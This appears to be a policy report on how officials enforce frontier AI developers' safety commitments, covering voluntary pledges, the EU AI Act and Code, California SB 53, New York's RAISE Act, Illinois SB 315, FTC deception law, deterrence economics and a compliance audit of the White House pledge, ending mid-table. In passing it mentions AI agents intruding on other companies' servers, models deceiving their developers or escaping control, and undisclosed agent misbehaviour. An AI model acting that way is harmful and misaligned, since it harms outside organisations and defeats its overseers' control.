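# Government enforcement of AI developers' safety commitments: who is punished, for what, and how heavily

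## What AI developers have promised and who can enforce it

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have made public promises about safety since 2023. They have promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, protect them from theft, publish the test results and report serious incidents. These promises are called safety commitments, whether companies make them voluntarily or because the law requires it. At first, almost none were legally binding. By the end of 2026 some are, and EU, US federal and US state officials can investigate a developer that breaks its commitments. Some of these officials can also fine the developer, and the European Commission can take its model off the market.

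Officials have considerable discretion over whom to investigate under these powers and how hard to press. Their decisions may depend on how serious the violation is, how politically close the violator is to the enforcer (through alliance, donations, contracts or shared policy aims), or how much press coverage the violation gets. Judging which of these factors matter requires knowing which promises bind which companies and what the penalties are for breaking them.

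### Pledges and frameworks

The White House pledge of July 2023 is the oldest of the collective promises. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the Biden administration to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find flaws before release. They also agreed to share information about risks, to guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers, produced by training, that make up a model) and to publish reports on what each model can and cannot do. Eight more companies joined that September. The pledge set no penalty for breaking it and appointed no one to check compliance, and the companies meant it to last only until regulation covered the same issues.

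The promises from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific. Twenty companies have signed these Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Each company promised to publish a safety framework describing the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds it had set for itself. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in February 2025, so outsiders could check compliance. They found that companies kept their pledges unevenly, but no official had the power to act on those findings.

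Developers also make agreements directly with officials. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body for AI models, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. An executive order of June 2026 set up a wider voluntary scheme for pre-release access to models. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary.

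Developers' most detailed commitments are now in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework differ in their terms but work in roughly the same way. The company lists capabilities it would consider dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and tests new models for them. If a model crosses a threshold, the company has committed to putting certain safeguards in place before it goes further. But the company also sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can revise the document when it likes, so unless a law backs the framework, the company itself judges whether it has kept its commitments.

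### The European code

The European Union's arrangement falls between a pledge and a law. Its AI Act of 2024 puts duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, and heavier duties on providers whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk for any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives few details on how to do this. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, provides them in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that follow the safety chapter write a safety framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office.

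Signing the Code is optional, but the Act binds developers whether or not they sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and the large Chinese developers were not on the list. Signatories gain a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission expects other developers to show compliance by their own means, and has warned that they may get more requests for information (formal demands for documents or answers).

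The Commission has therefore announced in advance that it will treat developers differently depending on whether they sign, which any developer can do. If a later count shows that Meta received more requests for information than OpenAI, anyone interpreting it would need to account for this policy before attributing the difference to bias.

### When a statute adopts the developer's own promise

A developer's safety promise can become enforceable in two ways. A statute can require the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, or an official can treat a broken public promise as a misleading statement under a deceptive practices law, a consumer law that also covers false advertising.

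California was the first US state to regulate frontier models by statute. Its SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The main duties fall on "large frontier developers". The statute's text, in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework.

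California's SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own safety framework. The framework must address ten topics, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and the risks from models used only internally, but the company sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards. Suppose a framework promises an outside evaluation before every major release and the company releases a model without one. Under the Seoul pledge the company would only have been embarrassed, but under SB 53 the state attorney general can sue, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation.

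This approach is weak against companies that promise little, because they have little to break. Companies can also withdraw promises. SB 53 allows material changes to a framework as long as the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it gives the attorney general no express power to reject the justification. A developer can therefore legally drop a safeguard it finds inconvenient, but it must still have a framework and follow it.

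SB 53 adds some duties that do not depend on the framework's wording. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Such incidents are limited to (1) theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, if someone dies or is injured; (2) harm from a catastrophic risk, which by definition involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; and (3) a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An AI agent that broke into another company's servers but hurt nobody would often not qualify.

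New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter than California's law but ended up close to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same revenue threshold as California's law and the same duty to follow one's own framework, but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. It also creates a standing office within the Department of Financial Services, which large developers fund and which can write further rules. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with that office, including the names of their major owners, before they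 may develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a licence, but the listed penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day ($365,000 for a full year) plus any fees owed.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, a newspaper in suburban Chicago. Its main novelty is an annual audit, since the California and New York laws don't require regular outside checks on compliance. Under the enacted text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor to report whether it has substantially complied, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must then publish a redacted copy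 of the report and send it to the attorney general. The duties to undergo audits and to have and follow a framework begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

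| Law | Enforcer | Start date | What counts as a violation | Penalty ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | 1 January 2026 | Not publishing or sending a required document; a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance; not reporting an incident; not following one's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general; Department of Financial Services for disclosure filings | 1 January 2027 | As in California, plus a missing or false disclosure statement | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for filing failures |
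| Illinois SB 315 | State attorney general | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Breach of the Act, whose duties include following one's own framework, yearly audits and incident reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | Intentional or negligent breach of a provider's duties; withholding or falsifying information; refusing access for an evaluation; ignoring a required measure | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
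| FTC Act, section 5 | Federal Trade Commission | Long in force | An unfair or deceptive practice | No fine for a first violation; over $50,000 for each violation of an existing order |

Earlier versions of both American laws set higher maximum penalties. California cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the state legislature. New York's amendment made the same tenfold cut. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the original act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. For a developer that has just reached $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the share shrinks as the company grows. The European ceiling rises with turnover once 3% of turnover exceeds the €15 million floor, which happens at €500 million. A company with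 a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million.

Two details of the state laws make it harder to estimate how much a company could be fined. SB 53 does not define a single violation, so it is unclear whether a company that skips five promised tests on one model has violated the law once or five times. The main penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that has trained a frontier model must still report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but those clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

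### Broken promises as misleading statements

Treating a broken safety promise as deception does not require an AI-specific law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices across the United States, and every state has a similar statute. Since 1983, the policy of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been to treat a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect their choices. If a developer tells customers it tests every model before release but does not, its statement fits this definition fairly well.

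The precedent for enforcing such promises comes from privacy cases. Since the late 1990s the FTC has treated a company's privacy policy as a promise to its users and a breach of that policy as deception, although no general federal privacy law required most companies to have a policy. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC charged it with violating an earlier settlement of such a case.

How well this carries over to AI safety is less certain. Many safety commitments concern the future. If a company sincerely announced a plan in 2024 and dropped it in 2026, the announcement was not false when the company made it, so an official would have to show that the company kept presenting the plan as current after dropping it. Courts also tend to dismiss vague claims about "taking safety seriously" as sales talk. Materiality may also be hard to show, because someone choosing a chatbot may not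 care whether the developer finished its bioweapons tests. However, the FTC presumes that express claims are material, and business customers may well ask about such tests. The easiest case would involve a specific false claim, such as a published safety report that describes a test nobody ran.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act ban developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their own frameworks. Unlike in a consumer deception case, an attorney general who sues need not show that the statement could have swayed a buyer. But a developer can defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Neither law extends that defence to a failure to follow the framework.

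Older laws may expose developers to larger penalties than the new statutes do. California's unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations could bring $1 million in penalties, the maximum for one violation of SB 53. Courts applying California's consumer statutes have sometimes counted each affected customer as a separate violation, but it is unclear how they would count violations for a promise on a web page that few users read.

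State attorneys general have mostly used the older laws. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that many states have sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations, and that a few have filed or are considering actions over AI agents that intruded on other companies' websites. Officials in these cases have generally relied on consumer protection law. California has gone to court after the agent incidents of 2026. The law firm Benesch points out that the state had long warned that existing consumer law applies to AI.

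### What each enforcer can do

The European Commission has the widest range of powers, and it alone enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can begin with an informal dialogue, then formally request documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then require the developer to comply or to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can restrict the model's availability or have the developer withdraw or recall it from the European market. It can fine developers for breaking the rules, and also for giving false answers or refusing access, even if the model itself complies. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

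The FTC usually starts with a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Most of its cases end in a consent order, a settlement that may bind the company for 20 years. The agency can order a company to stop a first deception but cannot fine it for one, and the large fines come when a company violates a consent order. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2021, the FTC has had much more trouble recovering money for consumers. In several settlements, it has also made companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data, which for an AI developer could mean losing a model.

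State attorneys general can demand documents, negotiate settlements and sue. Under general consumer law, they can often seek penalties, refunds for customers and an injunction, which is a court order that stops a practice, but the penalty clauses of the frontier AI statutes, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, provide only for monetary penalties. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills it compared from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

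Enforcing these laws also requires staff. On 17 November 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, lend technical expertise to other investigations in her office and draft policy proposals, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It will also enforce laws on companion chatbots, data security and AI-generated intimate images, so it will have to divide its time between frontier developers and a much larger number of ordinary businesses. Legal 500 says it is apparently the first state enforcement team in the country to work only on AI, and that the office was still hiring lawyers for it in late November. The unit cannot enforce the RAISE Act until the law takes effect in January.

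### Who may sue, and who finds out

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. Customers, competitors and campaign groups cannot sue under it when a developer fails to publish a framework or report an incident. The RAISE Act expressly rules out private suits, and only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. Private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act either. This matters for treating developers evenly, because if the enforcer decides not to pursue one of them, nobody else can bring the case under that statute.

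People injured by an AI system can still sue under ordinary law, such as product liability, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act both leave other legal duties in place. Many state consumer laws also allow private suits, but in California a plaintiff must have lost money or property, and someone who merely objects to a skipped safety test seldom will have. In Europe, companies that build products on a general-purpose model can file a complaint with the AI Office, but the Commission decides whether to act on it.

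SB 53 makes one exception, for whistleblowers. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The legislature removed contractors from the bill, so they don't have this protection. According to CSIS's comparison, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, although James's office issued an alert in September 2026 urging AI workers to come forward.

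Whistleblowers matter more because incident reports in all three states are exempt from public records laws. The public gets only a yearly summary with the names removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. An individual incident becomes known only if the developer, an employee or a journalist discloses it, or if the state sues. Any comparison of known violations with known sanctions is therefore limited to cases that became public, which may not be representative.

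The federal government can also challenge the state laws. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to fight state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body, so a company's federal contracts can narrow what California can enforce against it.

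## Why an enforcer may punish unevenly, and what a penalty is worth

Whether SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million or the EU's 3% of turnover would stop a company from breaking a promise depends on how much the company would gain by breaking it and how likely it is to be fined.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time and money in other ways. For a company that cares only about average returns, this becomes a simple rule. A violation pays when

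gain > p × F

where F is the penalty and p is the chance of having to pay it. The product, p × F, is the expected penalty. If one violator in twenty pays a $10,000 fine, the expected penalty is $500. Becker measured p as convictions divided by all offences, including those nobody discovers, so p is low whenever violations are hard to detect, however strict the courts are.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue promises in its safety framework to get an outside evaluation before each major release. The evaluation would delay a new model by a week, and the delay would cost 1% of that week's revenue, or about $3.8 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which the company takes in about every 26 minutes. If a court counted the skipped evaluation as a single violation, skipping it would save money even if the company were certain to pay the maximum,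 so better detection alone couldn't deter it. A court would have to find at least four violations, or 39 if the chance of paying were only 10%. The European maximum of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, which would deter the company if the chance of paying were above 0.64%, or about 1 in 156. But the Commission can impose less than the maximum. If the company expected to pay a tenth of it ($60 million), the break-even chance would rise to 6.4%.

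Fines are only part of what a company can lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a reputational loss, L, to the fine, F, in an example based on Indian data protection law. A company complies if compliance costs less than p × (F + L), where p is the chance of both a breach and a sanction. If compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the fine is 2.5 billion, the reputational loss is 1 billion and p is 15%, not complying costs 525 million on average. Complying stays cheaper until p falls below 2.9%, so the regulator's ability to detect violations limits deterrence in this example.

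California's fine is too small to deter on its own. With a 10% chance of paying it, the developer in the earlier example would have to expect a reputational loss of about $37 million for skipping the evaluation to become unprofitable. A sanction might therefore deter mainly by publicly confirming that the company broke its word.

The formula also treats a small chance of a large fine as equal to a large chance of a small one. But Becker reported that people with judicial experience generally think the probability of conviction deters more than the severity of punishment. According to an encyclopedia entry at FindLaw, he showed that offenders who respond this way must like risk, though later economists found that another version of the formula doesn't imply this. If developers respond this way, doubling the chance of a sanction would deter them more than doubling the penalty ceiling.

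### The enforcer's calculation

The value of p depends on decisions by officials. Becker asked how many offenders a society should leave unpunished, given that catching and convicting people costs money, but officials also have interests of their own. In a simple model of their choice, an enforcer acts against a violation when

H + B > C + K

H is the harm that acting prevents, including harm by other companies that the case deters. B is the public backlash the enforcer would face for not acting, such as bad press or lost votes. C is the staff and money the case would require, plus the risk of losing it. K is the political damage the enforcer would suffer from hurting that particular company.

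This model gives three predictions:

- Enforcers spare their friends, because K is higher for a company that donates to the official, supplies the government or shares its policy aims.
- Enforcers are more likely to punish violations that hurt them, because they give more weight to harm to themselves when they estimate H. An AI agent that broke into a state agency's servers would worry a governor more than one that broke into a small retailer's.
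- Enforcers are more likely to punish publicised violations, because publicity raises B.

The political scientist Richard Nielsen has tested the same predictions on foreign aid sanctions.

The effect of each term also depends on the others. Suppose two developers skip the same safety test, with H = 4 and C = 3, and nobody outside has noticed (B = 0). The enforcer acts against a company with no political ties (K = 0), since 4 is more than 3, but not against a major donor with K = 2, since 4 is less than 5. If a newspaper then reports both violations and B rises to 3, the enforcer acts against both, so the publicity changes the outcome only for the donor. If the violation were less serious (H = 2), the same publicity would lead the enforcer to act against the company with no ties but still not against the donor. Anyone testing the predictions therefore has to compare violations of similar seriousness.

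K can also be negative. An attorney general who campaigned against large technology companies may gain votes by suing one. Sparing a friend and pursuing an opponent can produce the same gap in treatment between two companies, so the gap alone doesn't show which happened.

Enforcers also face different political pressures. A state attorney general may find it politically convenient to pursue a company allied with a federal government run by the other party. So if one enforcer is lenient, another may still punish the company, unless the law has only one enforcer, as SB 53 does.

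### Capture and complaints

K may be high for a whole industry. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire the regulation they live under, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. This idea is now called regulatory capture, although Stigler's article never used the phrase (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*). ProMarket (2021) traces his reasoning to Mancur Olson's work on collective action. A small group of producers can organise to lobby, pay for campaigns and offer officials jobs after they leave office, while consumers are less organised and know less about the regulation.

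*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons AI is especially prone to regulatory capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three apply to frontier developers. An attorney general who wants to know whether a company ran its bioweapons tests properly may have to rely on the company's own engineers, or on experts who hope to work there.

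Stigler probably claimed too much. Another essay at ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's five core weaknesses. Capture also explains leniency towards an industry better than it explains unevenness within one. If every developer has the same influence, K rises for all of them, so capture makes enforcement uneven only when some developers have more influence than others. The tenfold cuts to the maximum penalties in California and New York helped every large developer. They are consistent with capture, but New York's amendment also brought its law closer to California's, which is a reasonable aim in itself.

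Enforcement can also be uneven because officials depend on others to report violations. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress monitors federal agencies. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the first, "police patrols", as centralised, active and costly. Legislators read documents, commission studies, make field observations and hold hearings. The second is "fire alarms", a system legislators set up to let citizens and interest groups monitor the agencies for them.

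Regulators that monitor companies face the same choice. The annual audits in Illinois will work like patrols, while California relies more on alarms from whistleblowers, journalists and the developers themselves. Alarms cost regulators little and direct staff to problems that somebody cares about. But some companies set off more alarms than others. A developer with a popular chatbot has millions of users, many former employees and reporters who follow it closely. If another developer committed the same violations while testing models internally, nobody outside might notice. People who complain also have their own motives, and a company may report a rival's violations while ignoring its partners'. Even an official who treats every complaint identically will therefore punish companies unevenly.

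### Legitimate reasons to choose cases

Enforcers with limited staff cannot pursue every violation. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models this for audits of "machine unlearning", the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model. The auditor's payoff is the fine times the chance of detecting a violation, minus the cost of auditing. More intensive auditing detects more violations but costs more, so the auditor stops when the extra fines it expects from another check no longer cover the cost of that check. It would therefore miss some violations even if it favored no developer. Where fines rise with turnover, as they do in Europe, an auditor with these incentives would also spend more time on the largest developers.

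New laws give officials a reason to bring test cases. SB 53 leaves it unclear what counts as one violation, so California's attorney general might start with a case with clear facts and use it to get a ruling that applies to every developer. The first company would have some reason to feel singled out, but the choice could still be reasonable.

Publicity can be a legitimate consideration too. Other developers can learn only from cases they hear about, so a well-known case deters more companies and raises H as well as B. Officials who punish publicised violations more often may therefore be trying to deter other companies rather than to avoid criticism.

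Violations that look alike on paper may also differ in seriousness. Of two companies that fail to report an incident, one may have hidden it deliberately while the other misread the deadline. One may also have handed over its records promptly while the other made officials go to court for them. Officials can reasonably treat the two differently, as long as they apply the same standard to friends and opponents. If an attorney general offers cheap settlements to companies that cooperate, a cooperative opponent should get the same terms as a cooperative donor.

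### Measuring selectivity

Sanction counts are a poor measure of selectivity, because officials detect a larger share of some companies' violations than of others'. Suppose developers A and B each commit 10 equally serious violations. Reporters and former employees watch A closely, so officials learn of 50% of its violations but only 20% of B's. Officials then sanction 40% of the violations they know about, regardless of who committed them. On average, A receives 2 sanctions and B receives 0.8, so A's count is 2.5 times B's, even though officials favour neither company.

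| Scenario | Detected violations (A, B) | Share of detected violations sanctioned (A, B) | Expected sanctions (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 5, 2 | 40%, 40% | 2, 0.8 |
| Officials favour B | 5, 2 | 40%, 10% | 2, 0.2 |
| Officials favour A | 5, 2 | 10%, 40% | 0.5, 0.8 |

If officials favour B and sanction only 10% of its detected violations, B's expected number of sanctions falls to 0.2. If they favour A instead, the expected numbers are 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B. These look fairly even, but a detected violation is four times as likely to bring a sanction if B committed it. To find favouritism, a researcher should divide sanctions by detected violations and compare the rates for violations of similar kind and seriousness.

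Deterrence depends on the share of all violations that officials punish, which is Becker's p. Under equal treatment, p is 20% for A and 8% for B. With a fine of $1 million, the expected penalty per violation is $200,000 for A and $80,000 for B. B therefore has less reason than A to keep its promises, even though officials treat the two equally once they catch a violation.

Favouritism can also affect detection. If officials know little about B because they never send it requests for information, dividing by detected violations hides the favour. A researcher should also count early steps such as requests and audits, and ideally start from a list of violations that the enforcer didn't compile. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) uses such an outside list to study corporate disclosure. It takes 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 US securities filings from 328 of the organisations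 involved, and compares incidents with what those organisations disclosed before and after them. A similar comparison with enforcement records could show which publicly known violations officials ignored, though it would miss any that never became public.

Even the right ratio is unreliable when there are few cases. Suppose officials know of two violations by B. B has a 36% chance of receiving no sanctions under equal treatment, where officials sanction 40% of its violations, and an 81% chance if they sanction only 10%. The absence of sanctions would therefore be weak evidence of favouritism. A researcher would need about 32 detected violations by each developer to tell a 40% rate from a 10% rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. The AI enforcement record up to December 2026 is much too small for that.

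### The disclosure problem

Officials may know more about one company than another only because the first reports more of its own violations. If they punish that company for what it reveals, both companies learn to reveal less.

Criminologists call the offences missing from official records the "dark figure". *Deviant Machines* (2026) argues that the record of AI agents' misbehaviour has a built-in dark figure, because outsiders mostly see what developers choose to publish. A dataset from the research organisation Transluce moved the date of the earliest known agent activity back from May to March, and possibly to November 2025. The reports required by California's SB 53 would leave most of this gap, because nearly every incident that *Deviant Machines* covers appears to fall outside the law's definition of a reportable incident.

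Becker's rule also applies to the decision to report. Suppose a company discovers an incident that reveals a violation with a maximum penalty of $1 million. Concealing the incident is a second violation with the same maximum, and officials have a 20% chance of finding out. Concealment then costs an average of $400,000, which is 20% of $2 million. The company will come forward only if it expects to pay less than that for the violation it admits, so it would stay silent if officials always sought the full $1 million.

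Some evidence suggests that companies behave this way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that companies trying to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that they bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It reports evidence of this in cyber insurance and says there is no reason to expect AI to be different. Burying the findings also keeps other companies from learning from the incident.

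Disclosure can also make companies safer. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research on US mines, where injuries became less common after the law required operators to include safety records in their reports to investors. AI providers also narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. In both cases, the disclosure did not depend on companies volunteering the information.

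One solution is to protect those who report. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), European aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reports, removes identifying details and doesn't punish the people who report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that reporting systems may work better with safe harbours (legal protections for those who report). It recommends mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, so that officials don't rely on the developers alone. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also suggested safe harbours, to reveal risks early enough to act on them.

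But these protections make favouritism harder to detect. When a developer reports an incident and pays nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it benefited from a general rule or from its connections, especially when the report is confidential. A published discount for every developer that reports its own violations would help. In the example above, the discount would have to exceed 60% of the maximum penalty to make reporting worthwhile.

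### Models of developers, regulators and the press

Developers can respond to enforcement by making fewer promises as well as by reporting less. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) is more optimistic about enforcing voluntary promises. It models companies racing to dominate a field with AI, using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to switch to strategies that earn more. In the model, punishing all risk-taking can harm society through over-regulation. When companies can choose whether to make a binding safety commitment, and peers or an institution punish those that break one, society benefits in every version of a short race that the paper considers. This benefit depends on broken commitments actually being punished, and a company politically close to the government might be exempted.

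Later models allow for regulators that don't do their job. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), regulators pursue their own interests, as developers and users do, and regulate effectively only if they have an incentive to. Governments can reward good regulators, which produces some safe development if AI isn't too risky for users. Or users can base their trust on how effective the regulators are, which works if regulation isn't too expensive.

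Users need some way of knowing how effective a regulator is. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds commentators, who represent the press and other opinion leaders. Developers choose between safe and unsafe products. Regulators choose whether to pay for effective enforcement, and they benefit when more people use AI, for example through taxes on sales. Users either follow the commentators' recommendations or don't adopt AI. Commentators can pay for an investigation, which always reveals the truth, or make an uninformed recommendation.

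The outcome depends on whom the commentators investigate. If they report accurately on developers, users avoid unsafe products, so developers build safe ones. Regulators then stop enforcing, because enforcement costs them money and there is nobody left to punish. If commentators report accurately on regulators instead, users adopt AI only where the regulator is effective. In the model, a regulator gains 4 from adoption and loses all of it by being lax, so it enforces as long as enforcement costs less than 4. Developers then choose safety, following Becker's rule with p = 1, because the punishment (1.5) exceeds the extra cost of safety (0.5).

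Both outcomes require commentators to investigate, which they do only if accurate reports bring them enough credit or wrong ones bring them enough embarrassment. When both incentives are low, accurate reporting collapses and unsafe development increases. Balabanova and colleagues also had the language models GPT-4o and Mistral Large play all four roles for a single round. The simulated regulators were always lax when commentators investigated developers, as the theory predicts. They were also mostly lax when commentators investigated regulators, which the theory doesn't predict. Since the language models only chose between payoffs listed in a prompt, these results are weak evidence of how real officials would behave.

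Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, left out the government altogether. Users can always adopt AI, never adopt it, pay a small fee to follow a reliable outlet, or follow a free outlet that guesses. The reliable outlet judges a developer correctly with probability q. If every user follows it, the model's payoffs imply that safe development pays when

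(2q − 1) × b > c

where b is what a developer gains from adoption and c is the extra cost of safety. With b = 0.4 and q = 0.9, a developer would spend up to 0.32 on safety. At q = 0.6 it would spend only 0.08.

In Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' model, even accurate reporting doesn't permanently keep developers making safe products. Once most products are safe, users stop paying for reliable information and adopt every product. Developers then return to unsafe products, which makes reliable information valuable again. The model was run from over a million different starting points, and 38.6% ended with only unsafe products and no users. Players could escape that state in simulations where they occasionally tried a random strategy. The model covers only harm to a product's own users, so it may not apply to catastrophic risks, which mostly threaten other people.

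*Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who deal repeatedly with the same developer and decide how often to check its products. It represents regulation only by the strength of punishment. In this model, stronger punishment favours safe development in the long run, and unsafe strategies persist when enforcement is weak. According to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), how public scandals change developers' incentives is still an open question for such models.

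Balabanova and colleagues treat all developers alike, so their model can't produce favouritism. However, it does include a cost to the regulator of punishing an unsafe developer, which would be higher for a politically close company. Suppose effective enforcement costs 0.5 and the regulator gains 1 for catching a violator. If commentators investigate regulators and all users follow their advice, the regulator does better with effective enforcement unless punishing the developer costs more than 4.5. If the commentators guess and are right half the time, the regulator does better with lax enforcement whenever the political cost is above zero. The exact thresholds depend on the values chosen, but in this version of the model, commentators' scrutiny of the regulator makes it worthwhile to punish a politically close company.

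## Audits of whether developers kept their promises

Several outside groups have tried to check how well AI companies keep their safety commitments. Testing for favouritism in enforcement requires an independent list of violations, which these audits could supply. But most of them grade companies instead of recording individual violations, so their results are harder to compare with enforcement records than they look.

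### The study of the White House pledge

The most detailed audit, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 White House pledge. Fifteen companies signed in 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The pledge contains eight commitments, many of them too vague to check as written. The researchers therefore split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the pledge. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company scored 1 if its own public documents showed that it had done what the excerpt describes, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count.

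The team scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores. They collected each company's main documents, such as blog posts, research papers, model cards and safety frameworks, and then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for anything they had missed. They counted only what they had found by 31 December 2024. Two authors assigned all 480 scores independently and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team discussed the other 117 and settled on a score for each.

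The average company scored 53.3% and the median was 50%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% (25 of 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). Apple came last with 13.3% (4 of 30). The top six companies were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. Most of them got a point for sharing information about risks because they were members, but one point in 30 explains little of that gap.

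Scores varied even more between commitments than between groups of companies:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI content | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
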